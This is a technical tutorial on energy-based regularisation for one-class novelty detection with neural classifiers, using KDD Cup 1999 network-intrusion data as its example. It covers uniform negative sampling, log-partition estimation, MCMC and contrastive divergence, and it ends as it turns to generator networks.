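# Energy-based regularisation for one-class novelty detection with a neural classifier

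## Why a classifier trained on familiar inputs needs a second term in its loss

One-class novelty detection is the task of deciding whether an input is unlike the training data when all, or almost all, of the training data are familiar. A neural classifier can do this if its output is high on familiar inputs and low on everything else, but ordinary training only makes the output high on familiar inputs. Energy-based regularisation adds a penalty to the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces. The penalty lowers the output across a bounded region of input space, so the output stays high only where the training data counteract it.

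Novelty detection is useful for spotting intrusions on a computer network because normal traffic is easy to collect in bulk, but nobody can collect examples of attacks that have yet to be invented. For the KDD Cup of 1999, a data-mining contest, the organisers turned seven weeks of network traffic into about five million connection records. Each record is labelled either "normal" or as one specific type of attack, according to the task description hosted by the University of California, Irvine. OpenML, a public repository of datasets, lists 24 attack types in the training data and another 14 that appear only in the test data.

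The dataset works better as an illustration than as a benchmark. Fraunhofer FKIE's *KDD Cup 1999* lists the dataset's faults, including many duplicate records and a test set that is 71% denial-of-service attacks.

Several neighbouring fields study nearly the same problem. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) separates them by what the training data contain. Novelty detection assumes a clean set of familiar examples, while anomaly detection allows for some unnoticed anomalies among them. Out-of-distribution detection usually starts from several labelled classes, and the model must both classify familiar inputs and reject the rest. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) makes a finer distinction. If the familiar class is cats, a dog is an anomaly, a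 rare breed of cat is an outlier and a new breed is a novelty. The review then drops this distinction because the detection methods are essentially the same for all three.

### Density, logit and energy

Familiar inputs follow some probability density p(x), which is large where these inputs are common and small where they are rare. The support is the part of input space where p(x) is above zero. Ruff and colleagues define anomalies as inputs with p(x) ≤ τ for some small threshold τ. In most applications p is unknown, but a detector doesn't need its exact values. Any strictly increasing function of p ranks inputs in the same order as p, so its negative can serve as a novelty score.

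A classifier can supply such a function. Its raw output for an input x is the logit g(x), which can be any real number. The sigmoid turns the logit into a probability:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x)))

The sigmoid function converts a logit of 0 to a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2.2 to about 0.9. A classifier with several classes has one logit per class. The softmax function converts these to probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence.

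The energy of an input is −g(x), so **higher energy means more novel**. The name comes from statistical physics, where low-energy states are the probable ones. Let Ω be a region of finite volume |Ω|, such as a box, that contains the training data. The logit then defines a density on Ω:

p_g(x) = exp(g(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫_Ω exp(g(x)) dx

Z is the input partition function, which makes the density integrate to one. It is the same for every x, so a detector that only ranks inputs can ignore it at test time. During training, however, it is a problem because it is hard to compute when x has many dimensions.

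### From a score to a decision

An energy becomes a decision once someone picks a threshold: the detector flags an input whose energy lies above it and accepts the rest. Familiar data are enough to set the threshold, because the share of familiar inputs above it is the false-alarm rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 normal connections have these energies:

−6.0, −5.8, −5.5, −5.3, −5.1, −4.9, −4.8, −4.6, −4.4, −4.2, −4.0, −3.9, −3.7, −3.4, −3.1, −2.8, −2.5, −2.1, −1.6, 0.9

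A threshold of −1.6 accepts 19 of the 20, or 95%. Five attacks of an unknown type then arrive.

| Attack | Energy | Normal connections with lower energy (of 20) | Decision at threshold −1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0 | 15 | accept |
| B | −1.9 | 18 | accept |
| C | 0.4 | 19 | flag |
| D | 1.8 | 20 | flag |
| E | 3.2 | 20 | flag |

FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Here it is 2 out of 5, or 40%. AUROC is the probability that a random novel input has a higher score than a random familiar one, with ties counting as one half. The third column sums to 92 out of 100 pairs, so AUROC is 0.92. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score familiar inputs higher than novel ones.

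The same scores thus give an AUROC that looks good but an FPR95 high enough to concern a network administrator, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Lowering the threshold to −2.8 would also catch attack B, but it would raise the number of false alarms from one in 20 to four in 20. Ruff and colleagues recommend accepting more false alarms where a missed anomaly could do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis, and fewer where a system monitors a large stream of data and false alarms pile up.

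Both metrics depend only on the order of the scores, and the usual loss on familiar data does nothing to fix that order.

### The loss on familiar data alone

Give every training input the label "familiar" and train with the standard logistic loss:

L(g) = mean of log(1 + exp(−g(x))) over the training inputs

An input with logit 0 contributes 0.693 to the mean loss, one with logit 5 contributes 0.0067, and one with logit 10 contributes 0.000045. The slope with respect to the logit g is −(1 − f(x)), which is always negative, so raising the logit always lowers the loss. The easiest way to raise it is to increase the bias of the last layer, which adds the same constant to the logit of every input, familiar or not. As the bias grows, the loss falls towards zero but never reaches a minimum.

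For any bounded function h, the output g = h + b brings the loss to zero as the constant b grows. This holds even if h ranks every attack as more familiar than every normal connection. A loss near zero is therefore compatible with every possible ranking of inputs, so the trained output gives no reliable information about novelty. A large constant output also brings the loss near zero, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

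In practice, training stops after finitely many steps, and the network may still rank inputs usefully by then because of its architecture and starting weights. This is luck, and further training can undo it. Salehi and colleagues describe this happening in Deep SVDD, a 2018 one-class method that trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a fixed centre c and scores a new input by its distance from c. After many training epochs, the network maps every input, normal or not, to a single point, a failure called hypersphere collapse. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) lists the usual precautions: choosing a centre other than the output of a network with all-zero weights, leaving out bias terms and using only unbounded activation functions. These rules make the constant solution harder to reach, but they also restrict which networks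 one can use.

### Why known attacks do not close the gap

An obvious repair is to add the attacks that are already known as a second class. The familiar inputs have density p₊(x), the known attacks have density p₋(x), and π is the share of familiar inputs in training. The best possible output of a two-class classifier is then

f*(x) = π p₊(x) / (π p₊(x) + (1 − π) p₋(x))

Where neither class has any data, this expression is 0/0. The loss is an average over training points, so in a region without any, the logit can take any value without changing the loss. Even where there is data, the logit tracks the ratio of the two densities rather than p₊ itself, so a very rare kind of connection gets a high logit if known attacks of that kind are rarer still.

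In *(1 + ε)-class Classification*, Borisyak, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2019) trained ordinary two-class networks on normal traffic from the KDD data plus one to eight classes of attack, with at most 1,000 examples of each, and tested them on the full range of attacks. The average AUROC was 0.571 with one attack class, 0.300 with two (worse than chance), 0.687 with four and 0.619 with eight. The standard deviations ran from 0.18 to 0.27, so much depended on which attacks were in the training set. A robust autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild normal records and uses no attack examples, scored 0.972. On this dataset, at least, normal traffic alone held enough information to find the attacks, but the networks trained with the two-class loss failed to learn it.

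The loss leaves a network's output unconstrained far from the training data. In a ReLU network, the most common type, each unit outputs either zero or its input, whichever is larger, so the whole network is piecewise linear. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a straight line going outward from the origin eventually stays inside one linear piece, where every logit changes at a constant rate. Under a mild condition on the weights, one class's logit exceeds the others by an ever-growing margin in almost every direction, so the confidence tends to 1. A network with a single logit is also piecewise linear, so along such a line its logit eventually rises without limit, falls without limit or stays constant, and the familiar data do not determine which.

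### Penalising outputs and penalising weights

The second term must lower the logit away from the training data while changing it little on the data. Borisyak and colleagues argue that this is sufficient for anomaly detection, which leaves considerable freedom in how to build the term. One can draw negative samples uniformly from Ω and train the classifier to reject them, or add log Z to the loss. Either method penalises raising the logit everywhere.

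Weight decay, a standard regulariser in machine learning, adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. This stops the weights from growing without limit, but it does not stop the classifier from giving every input the same output. If the penalty excludes the last bias, as it does in many implementations, setting all the weights to zero and letting that bias grow sends both the logistic loss and the penalty to zero. No other solution can do better than this constant one. Deep SVDD has the same weakness. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) gives its loss as the mean squared distance to the centre plus a weight-decay term. All-zero weights send every input to one point, and if that point is the centre, both terms are zero.

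Borisyak and colleagues argue that the weight regularisation in Deep SVDD works similarly to their own penalty because it limits the area where the output is high. That is fair for a linear model, where the weights are the slope of the output, but in a deep network the link between the size of the weights and the output at a given point is much looser. A penalty on outputs doesn't depend on this link because it acts directly on g(x) at chosen points x, and it applies to any architecture.

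Hein and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effect of weight decay from that of a penalty on the classifier's outputs. All of their image classifiers used weight decay, including the plain baseline. One variant was also trained on batches that were half noise images, with a penalty that lowered its largest class probability on the noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the baseline's average confidence was 0.825 on noise and 0.949 on real test images. The output penalty reduced average confidence on noise to 0.100, the lowest value possible with ten classes, and the test error stayed at 8.87%.

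The network's success on noise is unsurprising because it had trained on the same kind of noise. Photographs of house numbers are a harder test because neither network had trained on them, and there the penalty reduced FPR95 from 78% to 15%. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10, FPR95 stayed at about 72%. The penalty also failed at some points close to the noise images. When the researchers searched near each noise image for the most confident response, the confidence averaged 0.985. The choice of sample points therefore matters a great deal, because a penalty on outputs works where those points fall.

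The extent of Ω also matters. A second variant of the training searched for those confident neighbours and penalised them too, which cut the figure of 0.985 to 0.112. Hein and colleagues could still drive that network to 99.9% confidence by multiplying noise images by a large enough constant, typically about 45, compared with 8 for the plain network. The theorem holds for any ReLU network of this type, however it is trained. Changing the architecture can help. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class which, in a ReLU network, provably dominates the original classes far from the data. A training penalty can't provide this guarantee, so the practical answer is to make Ω large enough to contain every valid input. This is simple for images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, but connection records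 include features such as byte counts that have no natural upper limit, so someone has to choose the bounds of Ω.

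## Classification against a uniform background, 2001–2010

Once Ω has been chosen, the most direct way to lower the logit across it is to train the classifier to reject random points drawn uniformly from the whole region. These points, called negative samples, are labelled 0, the training inputs are labelled 1, and an ordinary two-class classifier is trained on both sets. With enough negative samples, no part of Ω is left without data, which the known attacks could not achieve. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) analysed this method in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* and described it as a well-known heuristic that lacked a proper justification.

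### What the classifier learns

With equal weight on the two groups, the loss is

L(f) = −½ [mean of log f(x) over familiar inputs + mean of log(1 − f(x)) over uniform points]

The uniform points have density 1/|Ω| everywhere in Ω. With unlimited data the means become integrals, and the contribution of each point x is

−½ [p(x) log f(x) + (1/|Ω|) log(1 − f(x))]

If the classifier is flexible enough, its output at one point doesn't restrict its output at another, so one can minimise this expression separately at every x. Setting the derivative with respect to f(x) to zero gives p(x)/f(x) = (1/|Ω|)/(1 − f(x)), and therefore

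f*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + 1/|Ω|)

The logit is the logarithm of f*/(1 − f*), which simplifies to

g*(x) = log p(x) + log |Ω|

The optimal logit is thus the log-density plus a constant, so thresholding the logit is equivalent to thresholding the density. This is the two-class formula from the previous section with a constant in place of the density of known attacks, so the rarity of those attacks no longer distorts the ranking.

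The second term also removes the trivial solution. Raising the bias until every logit is 10 still brings the loss on familiar inputs close to zero, but the loss on each uniform point is then about 10, so the total is about 5. The best constant output is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.693. The optimum f* has a lower loss than this unless the familiar data are also uniform over Ω.

Take familiar inputs that follow a standard normal distribution, with Ω = [−10, 10]. Here |Ω| = 20, and log 20 is about 3.00.

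| x | Density p(x) | Logit g*(x) | Output f*(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 2.08 | 0.889 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.08 | 0.519 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | −2.42 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.0000015 | −10.4 | 0.00003 |

The loss at this optimum is about 0.30, less than half that of the best constant. The output crosses 0.5 at x = ±2.04, where the normal density equals the uniform density of 0.05, and about 4% of familiar inputs lie beyond these points. Widening Ω to [−100, 100] adds log 10, or 2.3, to every logit. The ranking stays the same, but the crossing points move to ±2.96, beyond which only 0.3% of familiar inputs lie. Because the crossing points depend on the choice of Ω, a detector should take its threshold from the scores of familiar data rather than use the classifier's default cut-off of 0.5.

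All this describes the exact optimum. A finite training set from this distribution will almost certainly contain no familiar inputs near x = 5 or x = 8, so the classifier is trained only on uniform points there, and training keeps pushing both logits down. Which one ends up lower depends on the network, but this matters little for detection because both are far below the logits of the data.

### Random points as a measure of volume

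The earliest of these papers used uniform points to tune a detector rather than to train one. Khan and Madden (2013), in *One-Class Classification*, point out that familiar data alone can be used to estimate how many familiar inputs a detector rejects, but not how many novel ones it accepts. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, used artificial outliers to estimate the latter. Their detector was SVDD, the kernel method that Deep SVDD is named after. It fits the smallest sphere around the data, and a kernel function lets the boundary follow the data's shape. The user has to set how closely the boundary follows the data and how many training inputs may fall outside it. If these settings were judged on familiar data alone, a detector that accepts everything would score best.

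Tax and Duin therefore scattered points uniformly in and around the training data and counted how many the detector accepted. That share estimates the volume inside the boundary, relative to the volume of the region from which the points came. They then looked for the settings that minimised

Λ = λ × (share of familiar inputs rejected) + (1 − λ) × (share of uniform points accepted)

with λ = ½ in most of their experiments. In one of these they trained on 400 handwritten threes, which they had reduced from 1,024 pixels to about 30 features, and used 100,000 uniform points. The tuned detector rejected 24 of 200 new threes, or 12%, close to the 11% that the training data had predicted. Some of the rejected digits were perfectly good threes, but one was a 13 that had slipped into the dataset through a segmentation error.

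Tax and Duin also considered training a conventional classifier on the two groups, but advised caution. There must be enough artificial points to surround the data in every direction, and the classifier must form a closed boundary that rejects inputs far from the data. It must also cope with artificial points that fall among the familiar data and may greatly outnumber them. A ReLU network may not form a closed boundary, because its logit can rise again outside Ω.

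### Choosing the density level

Steinwart and colleagues turned the heuristic into a theorem. They define an input as anomalous if its density is at most some level ρ, where the density is relative to a known reference distribution. With the uniform distribution on Ω as reference, this relative density is h(x) = p(x)|Ω|, so h(x) = 1 means that familiar inputs are exactly as dense as uniform points. If familiar inputs have weight s and reference points have weight 1 − s, the probability that an input at x is familiar is

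s h(x) / (s h(x) + 1 − s)

This exceeds ½ exactly when h(x) > (1 − s)/s, so setting s = 1/(1 + ρ) puts the classifier's ordinary decision boundary at h(x) = ρ. In the normal example, 95% of familiar inputs lie between −1.96 and 1.96, and h is about 1.17 at both ends. A classifier trained with weight 0.46 on the data and 0.54 on the uniform points would accept exactly that interval. Training with equal weights and setting the threshold at a logit of 0.16 gives the same rule, and lets one change the threshold later without retraining.

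The equivalence also gives a way to compare detectors when no novel examples exist. The natural measure of error is the volume on which a detector disagrees with the true level set, but nobody can compute it because the true level set is unknown. Steinwart and colleagues prove that this error goes to zero exactly when the classification error approaches its lowest possible value. The classification error is

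s × (share of familiar inputs rejected) + (1 − s) × (share of reference points accepted)

and one can estimate it from held-out familiar data and the known reference distribution. It has the same form as Tax and Duin's criterion, with s in place of λ. Their choice of λ = ½ therefore amounts to looking for the region where familiar inputs are denser than the artificial outliers.

The reference distribution helps define what counts as an anomaly. Whether points are uniform depends on the scale used for each feature, so choosing a scale means making an assumption about anomalies. Suppose one feature of a network connection is its size, between 1 byte and 1 million bytes. If the reference points are uniform in bytes, 99.9% of them are larger than 1,000 bytes. If they are uniform in the logarithm of the size, only half are. Classifiers trained against these two backgrounds will rank some connections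 differently even with unlimited data, and familiar data alone cannot settle which ranking is better.

### When rejecting rare inputs is the right rule

Whether a density threshold is the best rule depends on where the novel inputs come from. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, studied this as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner knows p exactly and picks a rule that rejects at most a share δ of familiar inputs. The adversary picks the distribution of the novel inputs, and the learner tries to minimise the worst-case share of novel inputs it misses.

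Their first result supports the usual practice. If the rule must give a definite yes or no for each input, and the adversary has a wide enough range of options, no rule has a better worst case than rejecting the lowest-density inputs until the allowance δ is used up. "Wide enough" means, roughly, that if the adversary can favour a common input over a rarer one, it can also favour the rarer one at least as strongly. This holds when the adversary can pick any distribution. It also holds when its only option is the uniform distribution, so a density threshold is the right rule if novel inputs are spread evenly over Ω.

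The condition fails when novel inputs cluster where familiar ones are common. El-Yaniv and Nisenson give an example with three possible inputs, which have probabilities 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85 among familiar data. With δ = 0.1, the learner can reject the first or the second but not both. If the same inputs have probabilities 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97 among novel data, the density rule rejects the rarest input and catches 1% of novel cases, while rejecting the second would catch 2%. El-Yaniv and Nisenson think this case is realistic for intrusion detection, because an intruder who has watched legitimate users will imitate what they do most often.

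With an unrestricted adversary, the density rule is optimal only because every yes-or-no rule does equally badly. An adversary who knows the rule can put every novel input on a point that the rule accepts, so the rule misses 100% of them in the worst case. The learner can do slightly better by rejecting each input at random with probability δ, the false-alarm rate, but with δ at 5% this still misses 95% of novel inputs.

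El-Yaniv and Nisenson then required the adversary's distribution to differ from p by at least a set amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In simulations with 50 possible inputs and δ = 0.05, both randomised and yes-or-no rules did badly when the required difference was small. Randomised rules missed clearly fewer novel inputs until the difference became large. A detector with a fixed energy threshold is a yes-or-no rule, so it gives up some protection that randomness could provide against a deliberate attacker.

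A density rule can fail even when no adversary chooses the inputs. In one of Tax and Duin's experiments, the familiar inputs were patches of a texture made of long straws, and the novel inputs were patches of a similar texture with shorter straws. The tuned detector accepted 98.9% of the novel patches, and a mixture of Gaussians, which estimates the density differently, accepted almost 100%. The novel patches formed a tight cluster inside the region that the familiar patches occupied, so no boundary around the familiar data could have excluded them.

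El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that when a density threshold is the right rule, training against uniform points finds it. The result covers a family of loss functions, including the logistic loss. They assume that the learning method approaches the best possible classifier as the data grow, and that the region covered by the uniform points eventually contains essentially all the familiar data. The thresholded output then converges to a density level set that respects the allowance δ. They leave open how fast the procedure converges, since that depends on the classifier.

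They add that the background doesn't have to be uniform, provided that novel-labelled points become more frequent, relative to familiar ones, as the familiar density p(x) falls. If the background has a known density q(x), the optimal logit with equal weights is log p(x) − log q(x), so adding log q(x) recovers log p(x). El-Yaniv and Nisenson describe a 2008 method by Hempstalk, Frank and Witten that works this way, using a rough estimate of p as the background. Noise-contrastive estimation uses the same identity to fit unnormalised densities.

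### What goes wrong in many dimensions

The derivation holds in any number of dimensions, but it assumes that some uniform points land where the data are. Suppose the data fill a cube whose side is half that of the box Ω. In d dimensions, a uniform point lands in the cube with probability (½)^d:

| Dimensions | Chance of landing among the data | Ideal logit on the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
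| 28 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 19.4 |
| 784 | 10⁻²³⁶ | 543 |

The last row corresponds to a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. The ideal logits are for data spread evenly through their cube, where the data are 2^d times as dense as the uniform points. Real features are usually correlated, so real data tend to fill much less of the box than this.

During training, each familiar input raises the logit at its location with strength 1 − f(x), and each uniform point lowers it with strength f(x). At the optimum, the two effects balance. At x = 0 in the normal example, familiar inputs are about eight times as dense as uniform points, but each acts with strength 0.111, compared with 0.889 for each uniform point, so the effects cancel.

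In 28 dimensions, that balance holds only on average. With 128 uniform points per training step, one lands among the data about once every 2.1 million steps. In the steps between, only the familiar inputs act directly on the logit, and they push it up. The average gradient over all possible batches is still correct, but the number of uniform points that land among the data in a batch has a standard deviation about 1,400 times its mean. Borisyak and colleagues identify this potentially high variance as the problem with sampling directly from Ω.

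Meanwhile, the classifier's task is easy because it only has to separate the data from points that are nearly all far away, and many boundaries do that perfectly. As the outputs on the data approach 1, the upward push also fades, and training stalls before the logits reflect the density. For example, in 28 dimensions, a familiar input in a region ten times less dense than the rest should have a logit of 17.1 instead of 19.4. But the loss on a familiar input is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ at 17.1 and 4 × 10⁻⁹ at 19.4, a difference too small to affect training in practice. In 784 dimensions, the ideal output differs from 1 by 10⁻²³⁶, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss then depends almost as little on the ranking near the data as it did without a second term. The difficult novel inputs, such as attacks that resemble normal traffic, also lie near the data.

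Tax and Duin had the same problem when they tuned SVDD to recognise a texture from patches of 256 pixels. They varied the number of features they kept and the shape of the region containing the 100,000 uniform points.

| Region and features | Uniform points accepted | Other texture accepted | Familiar texture rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, 160 | 0.00% | 41.9% | 4.9% |
| Sphere, 35 | 1.44% | 40.0% | 3.0% |
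| Sphere, 12 | 4.99% | 15.6% | 6.5% |
| Box, 12 | 0.01% | 50.7% | 1.6% |

With 160 features, almost no uniform points fell inside even a loose boundary, so the procedure gained nothing by tightening it and settled on a plain sphere. With 12 features, the volume estimate began to work. Part of the improvement in the third column comes from rejecting more of the familiar texture, but the sampling region also matters. In the last row, which uses the same 12 features, nearly all the points sampled from a box were wasted in its corners, and the detector accepted half of the other texture. Tax and Duin concluded that sampling from a sphere is feasible up to about 30 dimensions.

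A tighter region Ω helps less as the number of dimensions grows. If its edges are just 10% longer than those of the data's cube, a uniform point falls inside the data's cube with probability 0.39 in 10 dimensions, 0.07 in 28 and about 4 × 10⁻³³ in 784. (Tax and Duin mistakenly put the ratio of the two volumes at more than 3,000 in 20 dimensions. It is about 6.7 there and reaches 3,000 only at around 84 dimensions.) Shrinking Ω also leaves more of the space outside it, where the penalty has no effect.

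El-Yaniv and Nisenson avoid that problem by using a grid. Their algorithm draws uniform points only in cells that contain training data, and it rejects any input in an empty cell without consulting the classifier. As the number of training inputs n grows, the cells must shrink slowly enough to still cover the data, and the suggested side is n^(−1/(d+2)). With a million inputs scaled to a box of side 1, the cells have side 0.03 in 2 dimensions, 0.63 in 28 and 0.98 in 784. In 784 dimensions each cell is nearly as wide as the box, so the points are hardly closer to the data than points drawn from the whole of Ω.

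Another approach is to keep Ω but draw the negative samples from regions where the classifier's logit is high, because that is where lowering it can correct an error. This requires sampling from a density that changes as the network trains, which takes far more computation than drawing uniform noise.

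## Estimating the log-partition term by sampling, 2002–2018

Energy-based models need exactly this kind of negative sample. Training such a model means fitting the density from the first section, P_g(x) = exp(g(x))/Z, to the data. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the network weights that make the training data as probable as possible under P_g. The loss is

L(g) = −(mean of g(x) over familiar inputs) + log Z

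Adding a constant b to every logit lowers the first term by b and raises log Z by b, so a larger bias no longer helps. With unlimited data and a flexible network, the minimum is g(x) = log p(x) plus a constant, which gives the same ranking as classification against uniform points. However, log Z is hard to compute in high dimensions, because a grid with 10 points per axis takes 10 evaluations of the network in one dimension and 10²⁸ in 28 dimensions.

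### The gradient of log Z

Gradient descent needs only the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's weights, written ∇ here. Deriving ∇ log Z takes three steps.

1. By the chain rule, ∇ log Z = ∇Z / Z.
2. Ω does not depend on the weights, so the derivative moves inside the integral that defines Z: ∇Z = ∫_Ω exp(g(x)) ∇g(x) dx.
3. Dividing by Z turns exp(g(x)) into the density P_g(x), so ∇ log Z = ∫_Ω P_g(x) ∇g(x) dx, which is the mean of ∇g(x) over samples from P_g.

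Changing an input's logit changes log Z in proportion to that input's probability under the model. For example, if a region has only two possible inputs, with logits 2 and 0, the model gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Raising the first logit by 0.1 raises log Z by about 0.09, which is 0.1 times 0.88.

The gradient of the whole loss is therefore the mean of ∇g over samples from P_g minus its mean over the training data. Each training step raises the logit on the training data and lowers it on the model's own samples, and the two effects cancel once the samples match the data. Z does not appear in this gradient. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, show that most methods for training these models contrast data with negative samples in this way, and differ mainly in how they avoid or approximate Z.

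### Importance sampling from uniform noise

Points drawn uniformly from Ω can replace samples from P_g if each point is weighted in proportion to exp(g(x)). The mean of exp(g(x)) over the same points, multiplied by |Ω|, estimates Z. The method evaluates the network once per point.

If g(x) = −x²/2 on Ω = [−10, 10], the logit of the earlier normal example without its constant, the exact Z is 2.507. Ten random points might fall at −8.7, −6.9, −4.2, −2.6, −1.3, 0.4, 1.9, 3.5, 6.1 and 9.2. Their values of exp(g(x)) sum to 1.554, so the estimate is 20 × 0.1554 = 3.11, which is 24% too high. The point at 0.4 has 59% of the weight in the gradient, more than the other nine combined.

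Now suppose that training has left a narrow peak, with a logit of 10 on an interval of length 0.001 near x = 5. Since exp(10) is 22,026, the peak adds 22.0 to Z. The true Z becomes 24.5, and 90% of the model's probability lies in the peak. A uniform point lands there once in 20,000 draws. With 1,000 points, the possible estimates are roughly these:

| Points in the peak | Probability | Estimate of Z | Estimate of log Z |
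|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 443 | 6.1 |
| 2 or more | 0.1% | 880 or more | 6.8 or more |
| (true value) | | 24.5 | 3.2 |

The estimates of Z average to the right value, but no single estimate is close to it. The estimates of log Z are biased, with a mean of about 1.2. In 95% of batches no point pushes the peak down, and in the rest a single point supplies more than 99% of the gradient. Reducing the standard error of Z to 10% would take about 1.6 million points.

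In one dimension, a network needs an extremely steep slope to produce such a peak. In 14 dimensions, a cube half as wide as Ω is already about as hard to hit. The uniform points then miss the peak formed by the familiar data. Singh and Jakob (2024) explain in their course notes, *MCMC*, that they turn to Markov chains because a good distribution to draw from is hard to find in many dimensions, which can make importance sampling impractical.

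### Chains that follow the logit

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces each sample by modifying the previous one. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm proposes a random move from x to x′. If it is equally likely to propose the reverse move from x′, it accepts the move with probability min(1, exp(g(x′) − g(x))) and otherwise stays at x. Z cancels because this probability depends only on the difference between the two logits. A move that lowers the logit by 1 has a 37% chance of acceptance. If the chain can reach every part of Ω, its positions eventually follow P_g.

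Purely random proposals make slow progress in many dimensions. Langevin dynamics uses the slope of the logit with respect to the input, ∇ₓg, which backpropagation supplies:

x′ = x + η ∇ₓg(x) + √(2η) ξ

where η is the step size and ξ is standard Gaussian noise. For the normal example with η = 0.1, each step brings the chain 10% closer to the centre on average, so a chain starting at the edge of the box needs about 22 steps to come within 1 of the centre. Where the logit is flat, the chain has only the noise to move it, and covering a distance of 10 takes about 500 steps.

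A finite step size also distorts the result. The samples in this example should have variance 1, but they have variance 1.05 with η = 0.1 and 2 with η = 1. A Metropolis–Hastings acceptance test removes this error. Dai and Du observe that many training methods omit the test and run a fixed number of steps.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the current point a random momentum and simulates a particle that speeds up as it moves towards higher logits and slows down as it moves away. After L small simulation steps, an acceptance test corrects the numerical error. The particle can travel much further between samples than a Langevin chain, so successive samples resemble each other less, but each sample needs about L gradient evaluations. The test rejects most proposals if the step is too large, and the particle may turn back towards its starting point if L is badly chosen. Borisyak and colleagues used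 this sampler and found that MCMC slowed training considerably, because every negative sample takes several passes through the network.

All these chains sample poorly when high-logit regions lie far apart. Suppose the familiar data form two equal clusters, each a standard normal, centred at −5 and 5. The density halfway between them is about 134,000 times lower than at either centre, so a chain in one cluster will almost never cross to the other. Annealing helps by dividing the logit by a temperature that starts high and falls to 1. At a temperature of 10, the density at the midpoint is 31% of its value at the centres, and chains cross easily. As the temperature falls, the chains must settle into the right proportions between the two clusters, which takes more steps.

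### What a bounded region adds

On an unbounded space, P_g may not exist, because the integral of exp(g) is infinite if the logit g is constant or rises without limit along some direction, as it can in a ReLU network. On a bounded region Ω, Z lies between |Ω| exp(min g) and |Ω| exp(max g), so any bounded logit defines a proper density. The logit of a continuous network is always bounded on a closed box.

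The chains can also start at uniform random points in the box, which places some of them far from the data, where an unwanted high logit may lie. The starting points don't have to match the model's distribution because the chains move towards higher logits, but where a short chain ends still depends partly on where it began. In the example with two clusters, suppose the network gives one cluster 99% of its probability. Chains from uniform noise still split almost evenly, since each moves to the nearer cluster. The negative samples then lower the logits too little in the more probable cluster and too much in the other.

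Chains must also stay inside Ω. An acceptance test ensures this by rejecting any point outside, where the density is zero. Unadjusted Langevin chains have no such test, so they need a rule for steps that leave Ω, such as reflection or clipping. If a coordinate's upper limit is 10, reflection turns a step to 10.3 into 9.7, while clipping turns it into 10. When the logit is constant, reflection keeps uniformly distributed points uniform, but clipping piles them up on the boundary. If each coordinate spends 5% of its time there, a sample with 784 coordinates has about 39 of them at an extreme value, and the penalty acts mostly on these unusual inputs.

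### Starting from the data or from the last update

Running every chain to equilibrium for each update of the weights usually takes too much computation. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) proposed starting the chains at training inputs and running them for a single step. Training then raises the logit at each original input and lowers it at the altered copy produced by that step. If the chains tend to drift away from the data towards higher logits, these updates reduce the drift.

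In Hinton's notation, P⁰ is the data distribution, P¹ is the distribution after one step of the Markov chain and P^∞ is the model's equilibrium distribution. Contrastive divergence is KL(P⁰‖P^∞) − KL(P¹‖P^∞), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It can't be negative, because a step of the chain never moves the distribution further from equilibrium. Its exact gradient contains a term for the effect of the weights on P¹. Hinton left this term out because it was hard to compute, and his simulations indicated that it was small and rarely opposed the other two terms.

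Running the chain for only one step reduces variance as well as computation. Equilibrium samples come from all over the model's distribution, and their variance can swamp the gradient. A sample one step from a data point closely resembles it, so most of the random variation cancels. Hinton compared this to using matched pairs in a clinical trial.

Contrastive divergence has a weakness for novelty detection because its negative samples stay near the data. Hinton acknowledged that the model might give high probability to distant regions that no chain visits. He thought this unlikely if the log-density is smooth, and suggested running long chains without any data to find such regions. He also warned that a slowly moving chain makes contrastive divergence small even when the model is poor.

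In one of his own examples, he fitted a model to two-dimensional data in tight clusters on a grid, with one grid position empty. When he drew 300 points from the fitted model with prolonged sampling, some appeared at the empty position. This may count as sensible generalisation in a generative model, but a novelty detector would accept inputs where it had no training data.

Persistent chains, which Borisyak and colleagues credit to Tieleman (2008), resume at each weight update from where they stopped at the previous one, rather than restarting from the data. A few steps per update then add up to a long chain over training, with the same computation per update as short chains started from the data. The weights must change slowly, because if they change faster than the chains can move, the samples reflect an earlier version of the network. A chain can also get stuck in a distant high-logit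 region, but this partly corrects itself because every update lowers the logit there until the chain leaves.

### A second network in place of chains

Chains have difficulty moving between sharp peaks of probability, so Kim and Bengio (2016), in *Deep Directed Generative Models with Energy-Based Probability Estimation*, replaced them with a generator, a network that turns random noise into a sample in one pass. They trained it alongside the energy function so that its outputs approximately followed P_g.

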